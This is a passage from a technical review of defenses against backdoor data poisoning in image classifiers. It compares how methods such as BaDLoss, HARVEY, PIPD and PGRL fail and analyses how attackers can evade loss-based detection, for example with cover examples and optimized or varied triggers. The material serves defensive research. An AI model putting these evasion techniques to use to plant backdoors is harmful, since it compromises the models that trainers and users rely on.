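
None of these methods requires the trainer to know the poisoning rate, though some contain fixed proportions that suit certain rates better than others.

| Defense | Trusted clean images | Fixed assumptions about the data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10, without labels | At most half the data is poisoned | Normal training plus several extra rounds |
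| CBD | None | The first model learns the trigger before it stops | 1.2 or 2.1 times normal |
| PIPD | None | The data contain poison, and the lowest 1% by loss includes some of it | 200 epochs before isolation, then 20 more |
| HARVEY | None | The half with the lowest loss contains most of the poison | 1.8 times normal |
| Decoy shortcut | None | The side branch can learn the trigger | 1.3 times normal |

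The time ratios are for CIFAR-10. The two figures for CBD come from Zhao and Wressnegger and from the decoy-shortcut paper, which used different networks and settings. HARVEY took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.60 for CBD and 0.56 for anti-backdoor learning. A later version of the HARVEY paper describes the method as slightly faster than both but reports the same running times.

Confusion training only cleans the dataset, so the trainer still has to train a final model, but can use any kind of model and reuse the cleaned data. The decoy defense has to be part of the final model's training, and its settings may need adjusting. On GTSRB, it failed until the term that separates the predictions had twice the weight that worked on CIFAR-10. A trainer who can't measure the attack success rate would have trouble finding the right weight.

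Defenses that work well against poison can also lower accuracy when the training data is clean. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-16-1, clean accuracy was 91.2% after ordinary training, 90.4% with the decoy branch, 85.9% with PIPD and 84.5% with CBD.

### When the first split contains little poison

HARVEY's iterative procedure reinforces whatever its first split selects. Suppose 250 of a dataset's 50,000 images are poisoned and are hard to fit at first, as in Shen and Sanghavi's experiment at about 0.5% poison. If 225 of them still have a high loss after the first 20 epochs, HARVEY puts them in the half it treats as clean. The reference model then trains on the other 25,000 images, of which only 25 are poisoned, and it may unlearn some of the 225. It could learn the easy clean images instead of the backdoor, and HARVEY would then discard many of those images and keep most of the poison.

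The procedure might still recover from a poor first split, because each round splits the whole dataset again and poisoned images can return to the suspected group. Unlearning also has only a hundredth of the weight of ordinary training, so even a few poisoned images in that group may teach the reference model the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test a poor first split. All their dirty-label experiments used 10% poison, and at that rate most poisoned images already had a low loss after ordinary training.

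Among these methods, only PIPD provides a direct test. Chen and colleagues mixed clean images into the 1% of suspects in PIPD's starting set. Even when 80% of this set was clean, PIPD found at least 99.7% of the poisoned images in each of five attacks and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the clean ones. Its formula uses the highest response among the suspects, so a few poisoned images can be enough to reveal a channel that detects the trigger.

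But a starting set that is 80% clean still contains about 100 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues also chose its clean images at random, whereas in a real failure the set would probably consist mostly of the easiest clean images, which may share strong features. If the set contained no poisoned images, PIPD would have no trigger response to find and could instead select channels that respond to those shared features.

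## When are poisoned examples learned no faster than clean ones?

A defense that identifies poisoned images by their low loss can fail in three ways. The network may learn the poisoned images no faster than the clean ones. It may learn them faster on average, but many clean images may reach an equally low loss. Or the trainer may isolate the poisoned images and still fail to remove the backdoor.

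### Attacks that a network learns slowly

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* provides the clearest evidence that networks sometimes learn poisoned examples no faster than clean ones, or even more slowly. Neel Alex and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, one at a time, and compared the average loss on poisoned and clean images over 50 epochs. The network learned some attacks faster than the clean data and others more slowly.

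Two of the triggers, a four-pixel checkerboard patch and a single altered pixel, were very small. Two were faint patterns over the whole image, one of random noise and one of dimples. The frequency attack added peaks to the image's discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The other two were clean-label attacks, SIG with sinusoidal stripes and Narcissus with an optimized pattern.

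The listed poisoning rate is 0.05% (25 images) for Narcissus and 1% (500 images) for each of the other attacks. These rates add up to about 6%, but Alex and colleagues report a total of about 8% and 1,500 images for the largest attack. One attack therefore probably had a rate of 3%.

They describe the order of learning for five of the attacks, partly from a run that combined all seven:

| Attack | Listed rate | Attacks present | Loss compared with clean images |
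|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1% | All seven | Consistently higher |
| Random noise | 1% | One | Harder to learn at low rates, easier at high ones |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | One | Higher until epoch 10, then lower |
| Frequency | 1% | All seven | Higher at first, lower later |
| Patch | 1% | All seven | Fairly similar |

The random-noise attack is the most informative because changing only the poisoning rate reversed whether poisoned or clean images were learned faster. At some rate between the low and high ones, the average losses on poisoned and clean images should be about equal. The linear example has a similar threshold, which depends on the poisoning rate and the trigger's strength.

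A backdoor that the network learns slowly can still work well. Without a defense, the noise attack succeeded on 99.99% of test images, though Alex and colleagues doubled the strength of the pattern for the test. The single-pixel attack was less effective, succeeding 67% of the time.

These results come from much lower poisoning rates and from a different network and training settings, so they don't contradict the fast learning that Li and colleagues observed at a 10% rate. Pretraining can also delay the backdoor, as it did in some of the film-review experiments. An attacker can add cover examples to weaken the link between the trigger and the label. Random cropping can remove a small trigger, which is the suspected cause of the BadNets exceptions that Wu and colleagues found.

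### Comparing whole trajectories

If poisoned images can have a higher or lower loss than clean ones, a trainer can look for unusual losses in both directions. BaDLoss, the defense that Alex and colleagues proposed, does this using 250 images that the trainer knows are clean.

The trainer includes these images in the training set, trains a network for 30 epochs, and records the loss on every image after each epoch. Training on several attacks at once produced sudden spikes in the loss, so the trainer leaves out any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the average of the last three epochs kept. Each image then has a trajectory of up to 30 losses.

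For each image i, the trainer finds the 50 trusted images with the most similar trajectories and calculates

score(i) = average of ln(‖sᵢ − g‖ + ε)

where sᵢ is the image's trajectory, g is the trajectory of one of those 50 trusted images, and ε is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. The distance ‖sᵢ − g‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between the losses. The trainer discards the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

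An invented example with three epochs shows why the whole trajectory helps:

| Image | Losses in three epochs | Distance from the trusted image |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted clean image | 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 | 0 |
| Another clean image | 1.9, 1.3, 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Poisoned, learned fast | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.73 |
| Poisoned, learned slowly | 3.2, 2.3, 1.2 | 1.73 |
| Poisoned, high loss then low | 2.8, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.94 |

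The fast and slow poisoned images are equally far from the trusted one. The last image has a normal loss in the second epoch, so a trainer who looked only at that epoch would miss it.

Comparing each image with its nearest trusted neighbors, instead of the average of all 250, allows for ordinary variation because a difficult clean image can match other difficult clean images. But a poisoned image can also match easy clean images, and the logarithm gives a few very close matches a lot of weight.

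### Results with several attacks at once

Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss for datasets that contain several attacks, which could happen if different people poisoned images on the web. For each dataset, they put all the suitable attacks into one training set, with at most one trigger per image. Imagenette and the full ImageNet, for example, had five attacks each.

| Dataset | Share poisoned | Mean attack success, no defense | Mean attack success, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
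|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8% | 81.1% | 7.98% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| GTSRB | 10% | 89.2% | 10.29% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Imagenette | 9% | 72.8% | 19.17% | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.28% | 88.6% | 15.61% | 58.0% | 54.5% |

BaDLoss has the same means on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB in the 2024 preprint and the final version, which added the other two datasets. However, the final version also includes a mean of 11.35% for what seems to be the same CIFAR-10 setting. Most of the difference comes from the random-noise attack, which has a success rate of 6.2% in the main results and 29.7% in the second set of results.

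That attack's success rate against BaDLoss also varied widely between networks: it was 3.3% on a ResNet-18 and 77.5% on a ResNet-34. The trajectories of its poisoned images may lie so close to those of clean images that small changes in training determine whether BaDLoss removes enough poisoned images to stop the attack.

The stripes were the most successful remaining attack on three of the four datasets. On Imagenette, BaDLoss lowered their success rate only from 56.5% to 53.2%. The striped images are correctly labeled, so a network can learn their labels from the objects pictured, and the images' loss trajectories may therefore look normal.

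The patch also survived on Imagenette, with a success rate of 35.6%. Alex and colleagues suspected that the small dataset made the trajectories noisy. Cropping is another possible cause. Their Imagenette training could crop a picture to as little as 8% of its area, which could remove the corner patch. They seem to have used much milder crops on the full ImageNet, where BaDLoss reduced the patch's success rate from 91.2% to 2.5%.

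BaDLoss did better than the other defenses in the comparison on most measures. Those defenses had mean attack success rates that averaged 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% on GTSRB. CBD had a slightly lower rate than BaDLoss on GTSRB, at 9.7%, but its clean accuracy was only 72%.

When the GTSRB training set contained a single attack, the mean attack success rate against BaDLoss was 32.7%, about three times as high as with all the attacks together. The mean against Neural Cleanse was 9.7% in the same tests. So BaDLoss is not reliably the better defense when the dataset contains only one attack.

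### The cost of discarding 40%

On CIFAR-10, the trainer discards 20,000 images to remove about 4,000 poisoned ones. Even if BaDLoss finds every poisoned image, the trainer also discards at least 16,000 clean ones, more than a third of the clean data. On ImageNet, the trainer discards about 480,000 images, of which at most about 3,400 are poisoned.

Alex and colleagues tried smaller and larger shares on CIFAR-10 with all seven attacks present:

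| Share discarded | Clean accuracy | Mean attack success | Patch attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.3% | 82.2% | 93.6% |
| 20% | 91.0% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| 30% | 89.9% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| 40% | 88.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 85.8% | 6.4% | 2.1% |

With a perfect ranking, discarding the 8% of images ranked most suspicious would remove all the poison. Discarding 10% had no useful effect, so thousands of clean images must have had more unusual trajectories than many of the poisoned ones. BaDLoss works partly because it discards 40% of the data, a share chosen using measurements of attack success that an ordinary trainer couldn't make.

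On GTSRB, BaDLoss also discarded a larger share of the clean images in small classes than in large ones. It discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes, which averaged 1,298 images each, and 52.5% in the smallest tenth, which averaged 140. It removed 95.1% of the poisoned images.

The trusted set may contribute to this. If the trainer chose 250 GTSRB images at random, only about one would come from a class with 140 training images, so unusual images from that class would have few suitable trajectories to match. Alex and colleagues suggest including a minimum number of trusted images from every class.

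The storage needed is minor compared with the extra training, which takes 30% as many epochs as the final training run. For 1.2 million ImageNet images and 15 epochs, the trainer has to keep 18 million loss values, or about 72 megabytes.

### When clean images have the same low loss

Even if the average poisoned loss falls first, easy clean images can still mix with the poison, especially at low poisoning rates. Suppose the network learns all the poisoned images and the easiest 2% of the clean images at the same speed:

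| Poisoning rate in 50,000 images | Poisoned images learned early | Clean images learned early | Poisoned share of the early group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 900 | 85% |
| 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 5% |

This calculation favors the defense because it assumes that the network learns the poison equally fast at every poisoning rate. But Li and colleagues found that the loss on BadNets images fell more slowly at lower rates. A low rate therefore shrinks the gap and increases the number of clean images among the low-loss ones.

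At least one defense still works at low poisoning rates, though. Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY at several rates below 10%, as well as at 10% and 20%, and it stopped all four attacks in that test.

Clean-label attacks create overlap in another way. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that poisoning a tenth of the target class gave a success rate of 48% for SIG but only 1.8% for CL. If a network hardly responds to CL's trigger, a low loss on the poisoned images must come mainly from recognizing the object and matching it to its correct label. The trainer would then learn little about the trigger by finding low-loss images.

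Networks can also learn some poisoned images slowly when the triggers are faint and varied. When Zhao and Wressnegger doubled HARVEY's loss threshold to 0.02, its reference model learned the images poisoned by the Dynamic and WaNet attacks less well, and HARVEY sorted those images less accurately, especially under Dynamic. A threshold meant to keep the model from learning clean images can also interfere with learning poisoned images whose loss falls slowly.

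The best time to isolate the poisoned images depends on the attack. Under Narcissus, selecting the images with low loss would pick out clean ones before epoch 10 and poisoned ones later. Around epoch 10, the average losses of the two groups are about equal. With attacks that the network learns quickly, waiting too long allows the loss on clean images to fall to a similar level.

A fixed number of epochs also means different amounts of training on different datasets. Twenty epochs amount to about 7,800 weight updates on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, and about 94,000 on ImageNet with batches of 256, so there is little reason to expect epoch 20 to suit both.

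Isolation is even harder when a dataset contains several attacks. If the network learns one attack faster than the rest, images from that attack can fill all 500 places in the isolated set. The trainer would then have no examples of the other triggers, even though every isolated image is poisoned.

Alex and colleagues tested low-loss filtering with all seven attacks present. The unlearning stage of anti-backdoor learning was unstable in their experiments, so they instead discarded the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. The mean attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell only from 81.1% to 63.9%.

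The filter greatly weakened only two attacks, Narcissus (from 99.9% to 5.0%) and the frequency attack (from nearly 100% to 14.9%). Only these two had losses that started above the clean loss and ended below it, so filtering after the losses crossed could explain the result. But the filter failed against both when each was the only attack, so the order of the average losses can't be the whole explanation.

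Attacks can also strengthen each other. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93.1% of the time alongside the other attacks. Its success rate was close to the patch attack's under almost every defense, which suggests that the network may have treated the two as versions of the same trigger.

### Failures after isolation

Zhao and Wressnegger tested the full version of anti-backdoor learning, including unlearning, as a comparison for HARVEY. The table gives the attack success rates:

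| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.46% | 0.37% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Trojan | 4.49% | 1.24% | 0.24% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Blend | 10.27% | 6.59% | 31.67% | 97.70% | 99.99% |
| CL | 0.83% | 0.84% | 5.44% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Dynamic | 9.03% | 6.32% | 3.89% | 11.32% | 0.00% |
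| WaNet | 4.14% | 55.81% | 5.56% | 99.92% | 1.68% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the defense failed badly only twice, against WaNet on the ResNet-18 and against Blend on Tiny-ImageNet. On GTSRB, it failed badly twice more, both times on the ResNet-18. The type of trigger alone can't explain these failures, because the defense stopped WaNet on the smaller network and on Tiny-ImageNet.

These end results don't show which stage of anti-backdoor learning failed, because Zhao and Wressnegger didn't report how many of the isolated images were poisoned. If most were, the unlearning stage failed, but if most were clean, the network had little chance to unlearn the trigger.

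The Blend result on Tiny-ImageNet looks more like an isolation failure. The attack was as successful with the defense as without it, while the same unlearning procedure reduced the success rates of four other attacks to nearly zero on the same kind of network. But a faint trigger might need more unlearning than a patch, and Zhao and Wressnegger used only five epochs, compared with up to 20 in Li and colleagues' schedule. WaNet's rate of 55.81% could come from a partly clean isolated set, incomplete unlearning or both.

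Counting the poisoned images in the isolated set would help settle this. Wu and colleagues did so for CL at a 5% poisoning rate and found that isolation had clearly failed. Researchers could also run the unlearning stage on 500 images known to be poisoned. If the attack still worked afterward, the failure couldn't be due to isolation.

The best evidence of an unlearning failure comes from Li and colleagues' test with 70% poison. The Blend and Dynamic attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time after unlearning. Poor isolation is an unlikely explanation, because even a random selection of 500 training images would have contained about 350 poisoned ones. The instability that Alex and colleagues observed is further evidence of problems with unlearning, though they gave no measurements of it.

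A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate while making the model less accurate on clean examples. With CL on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, anti-backdoor learning reduced the success rate to 0.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 79.4%. Completely forgetting one of the ten classes would lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points, so the model must have become less accurate on more than one class.

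### Default settings and larger datasets

The results in the table may be better than an ordinary trainer could expect. Zhao and Wressnegger tried six loss thresholds, from 0 to 0.5, and reported the one that gave the best defense. They found that the best threshold depended on the attack because networks learn different triggers at different speeds. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the threshold this way.

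Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used default settings instead. They reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. More than 73% of the reviewed defenses had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, the clean accuracy of anti-backdoor learning fell sharply as the poisoning rate rose:

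| Poisoning rate | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean accuracy | 79.9% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 53.1% | 17.9% |

The 62-point drop in accuracy may occur because the default threshold or unlearning settings don't suit this dataset. Isolating clean images by mistake doesn't easily explain it, because accuracy was highest with no poison, when every isolated image is clean, and more poison should make the isolated set purer. The averages aren't fully comparable, because the target class has too few images for Narcissus to poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100, but that difference seems too small to explain the drop.

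CBD needs the learning-speed gap because it relies on a first model learning the trigger early, but more poison didn't consistently help it. Mean attack success rates against CBD were 30.4%, 46.0%, 13.2% and 37.8% at the four poisoning rates above zero. On ImageNet, Abad and colleagues found that most defenses either left the attack working or, like anti-backdoor learning, destroyed clean accuracy.

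Attack success also depends on chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defense, at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defenses, but attack success rates varied widely for more than half of them. A single result, such as 55.81% for WaNet, could therefore be quite different in another run.

### Conditions and evidence

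| Condition | Likely failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low poisoning rate | The gap shrinks or reverses, and easy clean images outnumber the poison | Fairly strong for image classifiers; several studies agree on the direction |
| Very small or faint trigger | The network learns the poison slowly | Moderate; direct loss curves, but mainly from one study |
| Cropping that removes the trigger | The average poisoned loss stays high | Weak; a plausible cause that nobody has isolated |
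| Pretrained model | The network learns the main task first | Mixed; text studies disagree and use different measures |
| Many easy clean images | Individual losses overlap | Strong on CIFAR-10, from direct counts |
| Correct labels on poisoned images | Low loss doesn't reveal the trigger | Moderate; stripes often survived BaDLoss |
| Isolation at the wrong epoch | The isolated set contains too many clean images | Moderate; the best epoch varies between attacks |
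| Several attacks at once | The isolated set misses some triggers | Moderate for the failure, weak for this cause |
| Most of the data poisoned | Unlearning fails | Moderate; one study, at a 70% rate |
| Larger network or dataset with unsuitable settings | Isolation, unlearning or both fail | Strong that defenses fail, weak on which stage causes it |

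## Can an attacker keep the backdoor and remove the gap?

Most of the slow attacks described so far were slow by accident. An attacker who knows that trainers look for unusually low losses could try to design a slow attack deliberately. Li and colleagues thought this would largely defeat the attack's purpose, because a trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need much more poison. They concluded that the stronger an attack is, the more easily a defender can detect or disrupt it.

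### Is fast learning the price of a strong trigger?

A network only has to learn the trigger by the end of training, so a backdoor could in principle be learned late and still work. Using less poison slows learning, and some triggers still work well with little of it, although Li and colleagues also expected a slowly learned trigger to need more. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) put a patch six pixels wide on CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with 5% poison and 99% of the time with 0.3%, or 150 images. Anti-backdoor learning, set to isolate the 5% of images with the lowest loss, found 95% of the poisoned images at the higher rate but 2% at the lower one, which is less than the 5% or so that a random choice of the same size would have found.

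The attacker seems to have gained more from the large number of easy clean images than from the network learning the patch late. At the 0.3% rate, the poisoned images still tended to have lower losses than the clean ones after ten epochs of ordinary training, though the difference was less clear. But there were 49,850 clean images, so a small share of easy ones could fill the isolated set. D-ST, which works only if the network already responds to the trigger, found all the poisoned images after ten epochs.

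### Giving the same trigger two kinds of label

Cover examples, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels, can reverse the order of learning because they contradict the poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues trace them to a 2021 paper by Di Tang and colleagues and say they were originally meant to hide poison from defenses that inspect a network's internal features. When a trigger always comes with one label, the network can rely on the trigger alone, and the poisoned images form their own cluster. Cover examples pair the trigger with other labels, so the network also has to use the rest of the image, which leaves the poisoned images closer to ordinary ones.

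The linear example from earlier shows why this also affects speed. Suppose a fraction k of the data consists of cover examples from class −1, with the label −1 and a trigger feature of size a. Their labels are correct, so the average for the class feature stays at s(1 − 2r). But the poisoned examples push the trigger's weight up and the cover examples push it down, so the average for the trigger feature falls from r·a to (r − k)·a. Leaving out the private features, the margin of a poisoned example after one step is

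(r − k)·a² − s²(1 − 2r)

With r = 0.1, s = 1 and a = 5, the margin of a clean example is 0.80, and the poisoned examples fall behind as k grows:

| Share of cover examples, k | Poisoned margin after one step | Probability of the target class for a triggered input after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | Close to 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.08 | −0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.50 |

The last column differs from the first step because the poisoned examples gain influence once the classifier has fitted the clean and cover examples. They keep raising the trigger's weight until the classifier assigns the target class a probability of r/(r + k) for triggered inputs from class −1, which is the share of those inputs that have the target label.

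At k = 0.08, the loss on poisoned examples rises at first, yet the trained classifier assigns every triggered input from class −1 to the target class. At least in this simple model, a backdoor can be learned late and still succeed completely, contrary to what Li and colleagues argue. But the probability is only 0.56, so a small additional problem could make the backdoor fail.

When k is greater than r, the linear classifier no longer picks the target class. A deep network can still learn the backdoor if it can tell the poisoned examples from the cover examples in some other way. WaNet, for example, normally includes two decoys with a disturbed version of the warp for every poisoned image. If these decoys were ordinary cover examples, the linear model would give the target class a probability of only a third. But *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports a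 success rate of 95.8% for WaNet on an undefended ResNet-18. The network can learn to recognize the exact warp and ignore the disturbed ones.

### Clean images first

Guo and colleagues tested cover examples with AdapBlend, a 2023 attack by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. Besides adding cover examples, AdapBlend blends a second image into the picture and uses a different version of the trigger in training than at test time. Guo and colleagues compared it with the patch attack and with Freq, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint high-frequency pattern.

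For each attack, they trained a network for ten epochs and calculated how often a randomly chosen poisoned image had a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 would mean the loss was no help in telling them apart. The patch and Freq attacks scored above 0.5 at both poisoning rates, although closer to it at 0.3% than at 5%. AdapBlend scored below 0.5 at both rates, so the network tended to fit the clean images first.

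AdapBlend still produced a working backdoor, but it was weaker than the patch's. Without a defense, AdapBlend succeeded 82% of the time with 5% poison and 51% with 0.3%, while the patch succeeded at least 99% of the time at both rates. These results somewhat support the idea that attacks learned faster are stronger, but they clearly don't support the claim that an attack has to be learned fast to work.

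The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cover examples, because AdapBlend and the patch attack use different triggers. Guo and colleagues ran a closer test, using the patch at a 5% rate with and without cover examples. The network learned the backdoor without them, but with them the loss on poisoned images stayed well above the loss on clean images during the first ten epochs. However, the researchers trained both networks with part of their own defense, which leaves out images whose labels look wrong. A more direct test would use ordinary training and change only the number of cover examples.

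### How the earlier defenses fared

Guo and colleagues then ran eight existing defenses against these attacks. The table gives the share of poisoned images that six of the defenses found, followed by the share of clean images they wrongly flagged:

| Defense | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 95% (1%) | 2% (5%) | 0% (5%) | 0% (5%) |
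| PIPD | 95% (0%) | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Adaptive splitting | 100% (47%) | 12% (50%) | 39% (51%) | 33% (50%) |
| DBD | 99% (47%) | 100% (49%) | 97% (47%) | 100% (50%) |
| D-ST | 100% (8%) | 100% (7%) | 29% (27%) | 21% (19%) |
| Confusion training | 100% (23%) | 100% (41%) | 91% (62%) | 64% (69%) |

Anti-backdoor learning found essentially none of the AdapBlend images. PIPD also found essentially none, because it builds on the same low-loss images. The PIPD paper had reported success against AdapBlend, but according to Guo and colleagues, PIPD succeeds only when the attack leaves out its cover examples. CBD, which doesn't flag individual images, also failed.

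Adaptive splitting relies on the loss falling faster on poisoned images than on difficult clean ones. Cover examples presumably slow the fall on poisoned images, so the defense can fail to tell the two apart. It flagged a smaller share of the AdapBlend images than of the clean images.

DBD did much better because it sets aside the half of the images with the highest loss, which also explains why it flagged about half the clean data. So slowing the poison helps an attacker against defenses that look for low losses but exposes the poison to defenses that look for high ones. To escape both, the attacker would have to keep the losses on poisoned images close to those on clean images. (DBD has also failed badly against blended triggers in other experiments, so a trainer can't rely on it here.)

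The figures for confusion training come from a version with only 100 trusted images. With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training found nearly all the poison from every attack and flagged almost no clean images. Slow learning of the poison hardly affects this defense, because the defense starts from a fully trained network.

Cover examples don't defeat every defense that relies on the backdoor being easy to learn, either. Tang and colleagues' honeypot still blocked most of an attack that used cover examples on film reviews.

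### Two checks for fast and slow poison

Guo and colleagues propose prototype-guided robust learning (PGRL), a defense that combines a check that works on slowly learned poison with one that works on quickly learned poison. It needs ten trusted clean images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10, and trains on those alone for the first five epochs.

The defense first checks whether each image's label agrees with its features. It averages the feature vectors of the trusted images in each class to get a prototype, then assigns every training image to the class with the most similar prototype. It also keeps the classes at roughly equal sizes, since an undertrained network might otherwise assign nearly everything to one class. The network trains only on images whose assigned class matches their label. As long as the network hasn't learned the trigger, a patched truck labeled "airplane" lies near the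 truck prototype and fails the check.

The attacker's cover examples pass this check because their labels are correct. The network therefore trains on many triggered images with their true labels and few with the target label, so it learns to ignore the trigger.

Without cover examples, the label check fails. After five epochs on 100 images, the network still classifies poorly, and some patched trucks probably land near the airplane prototype by accident. The network can learn the trigger quickly from these trucks, and more patched trucks then move toward that prototype and pass the check.

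The second check covers this case. Every five epochs, PGRL measures how far each image's features are from those of the trusted images with the same label. The nearest 90% keep their full weight of 1, and the rest get lower weights, down to −1. A negative weight makes the network unlearn an image, but only until it stops predicting that image's label. This works when the poisoned images form a distinct group, as they usually do once the network has learned to rely on the trigger.

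The results show how much the checks depend on each other. These are the shares of poisoned images found:

| Method | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | AdapBlend, 5% | AdapBlend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement only | 1% | 5% | 98% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature distance only | 98% | 99% | 99% | 7% | 91% | 97% |
| Both | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 93% | 93% |

Label agreement is useless against Freq because Freq is a clean-label attack and creates no disagreement. Feature distance fails only against AdapBlend at the low rate, where cover examples keep the poisoned images close to ordinary ones.

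With both checks, every attack succeeded less than 2% of the time, clean accuracy stayed above 91%, and PGRL wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the clean images. The weakest result, for AdapBlend at 0.3%, left about 21 poisoned images unflagged. Training took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 without a defense. On 540,000 ImageNet images, PGRL lowered the patch attack's success rate from 97% to 1% and clean accuracy by one percentage point.

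PGRL needs few trusted images, but their number affects accuracy. With one image per class instead of ten, PGRL still stopped the patch attack, but it flagged 7% of the clean images and clean accuracy fell to 87%. Because the 90% is fixed, some poison would also have to keep its full weight if more than a tenth of the data were poisoned and got past the label check. Guo and colleagues report no poisoning rate above 5% for their experiments.

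### Combining cover examples with correct labels

PGRL seems vulnerable to a clean-label attack with cover examples. Correct labels would pass the first check, and cover examples would weaken the second by keeping the poisoned images close to the clean ones. Guo and colleagues tried this with Freq, but the cover examples cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 2% with 5% poison, and from 69% to 2% with 0.3% poison.

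The linear example suggests why cover examples weaken the backdoor so much more in a clean-label attack. In a dirty-label attack, the loss on poisoned examples stays high until the classifier learns the trigger, so cover examples only delay the backdoor. In a clean-label attack, the class feature alone soon lowers that loss. The classifier then has no reason to learn the trigger later, so cover examples can prevent the backdoor entirely.

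The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew PGRL in full and could use it to optimize a trigger. This attack succeeded 66% of the time against PGRL with 5% poison. But the same trigger fooled a network trained on clean data, without any defense, 63% of the time. The trigger mostly exploits weaknesses that networks have anyway, so its success is little evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor despite PGRL.

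### Optimizing the poison against the loss

Cover examples make the network learn the poisoned examples more slowly by changing which labels appear with the trigger. An attacker could instead alter the poisoned images themselves to make them harder to fit. How much harder the attacker can make them depends on what the attacker controls.

Some attacks refine the trigger while the victim's network trains, which requires control of the training process. The decoy-shortcut paper lists IBA and LOTUS among these attacks and therefore doesn't test them. Such attackers have little need to hide a learning-speed gap, since a user who receives only the finished network never sees the training losses. An attacker who can only supply data has a harder task, because the loss on an image depends on the victim's network, its random starting weights and its training settings, none of which the attacker can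 set. The attacker can only tune the images on a stand-in network and hope that the effect carries over to the victim's.

The decoy-shortcut paper tests this idea against its own defense, which uses a side branch to absorb the trigger early in training. The attack makes small changes to each poisoned image to keep a stand-in network's prediction for it uncertain, which is meant to make the image slower to learn. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defense and 0% with it.

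That fall probably overstates what the defense did. Clean accuracy was 88.2% before the defense, while undefended ResNet-18 networks in the same paper usually reach about 94%, so the 99.99% seems to come from the stand-in network, which had trained for only ten epochs alongside the changing triggers. The paper suggests that the triggers lose much of their effect when a network is retrained from new random weights. If so, the attack might have failed on a new network even without the defense. The paper reports neither that test nor the losses on the poisoned images, so it is also unclear whether the attack slowed learning in a new network.

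A related attack provides better evidence on speed. It tries to keep the side branch from learning the poison, so that the main branch learns it instead. This worked on the stand-in network, where the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time through the side branch and 99.8% through the main one. The delay that the attacker had built into the images did not carry over to a new network trained on the same data with the defense. There, the side branch again learned the poison first, and the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time.

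A third attack targeted the separation between the branches rather than the speed of learning, by making the features of each poisoned image resemble those of the original picture. Its success rate fell from 80.84% to 1.90% on WideResNet-16-1. It left more of the backdoor in the main branch than the other two attacks did, so making features similar may be more promising for an attacker than slowing learning.

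These experiments used one method of tuning the images and brief training. They suggest that a delay built for one network transfers poorly to another, but they don't rule out an attack whose delay transfers better.

### Varying the triggers and choosing the images

An attacker could also weaken the shared push toward the target class by giving every image a different trigger. Existing attacks that do this were not designed to equalize the losses on poisoned and clean examples, and varying the trigger doesn't seem to be enough to do so. The Dynamic attack gives each image its own pattern, but the loss curves of Li and colleagues show that its poisoned examples were still learned quickly. Patterns that look different to a person can still produce similar responses in a network.

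The choice of images could matter too. In the decoy-shortcut paper's experiments, PCBA, apparently a 2025 clean-label attack that selects its images and triggers together, succeeded 99.9% of the time on an undefended ResNet-18. It still succeeded 62.5% of the time against anti-backdoor learning and 74.1% against CBD, compared with 14.5% against PIPD and 0% against the decoy branch. But there is no sign that the network learned its poison slowly. Within six epochs, the gradients in the decoy branch grew to more than a thousand times those in the main branch, which suggests that the network learned the trigger early. Clean-label poison can evade low-loss defenses for other reasons, as SIG's stripes did.

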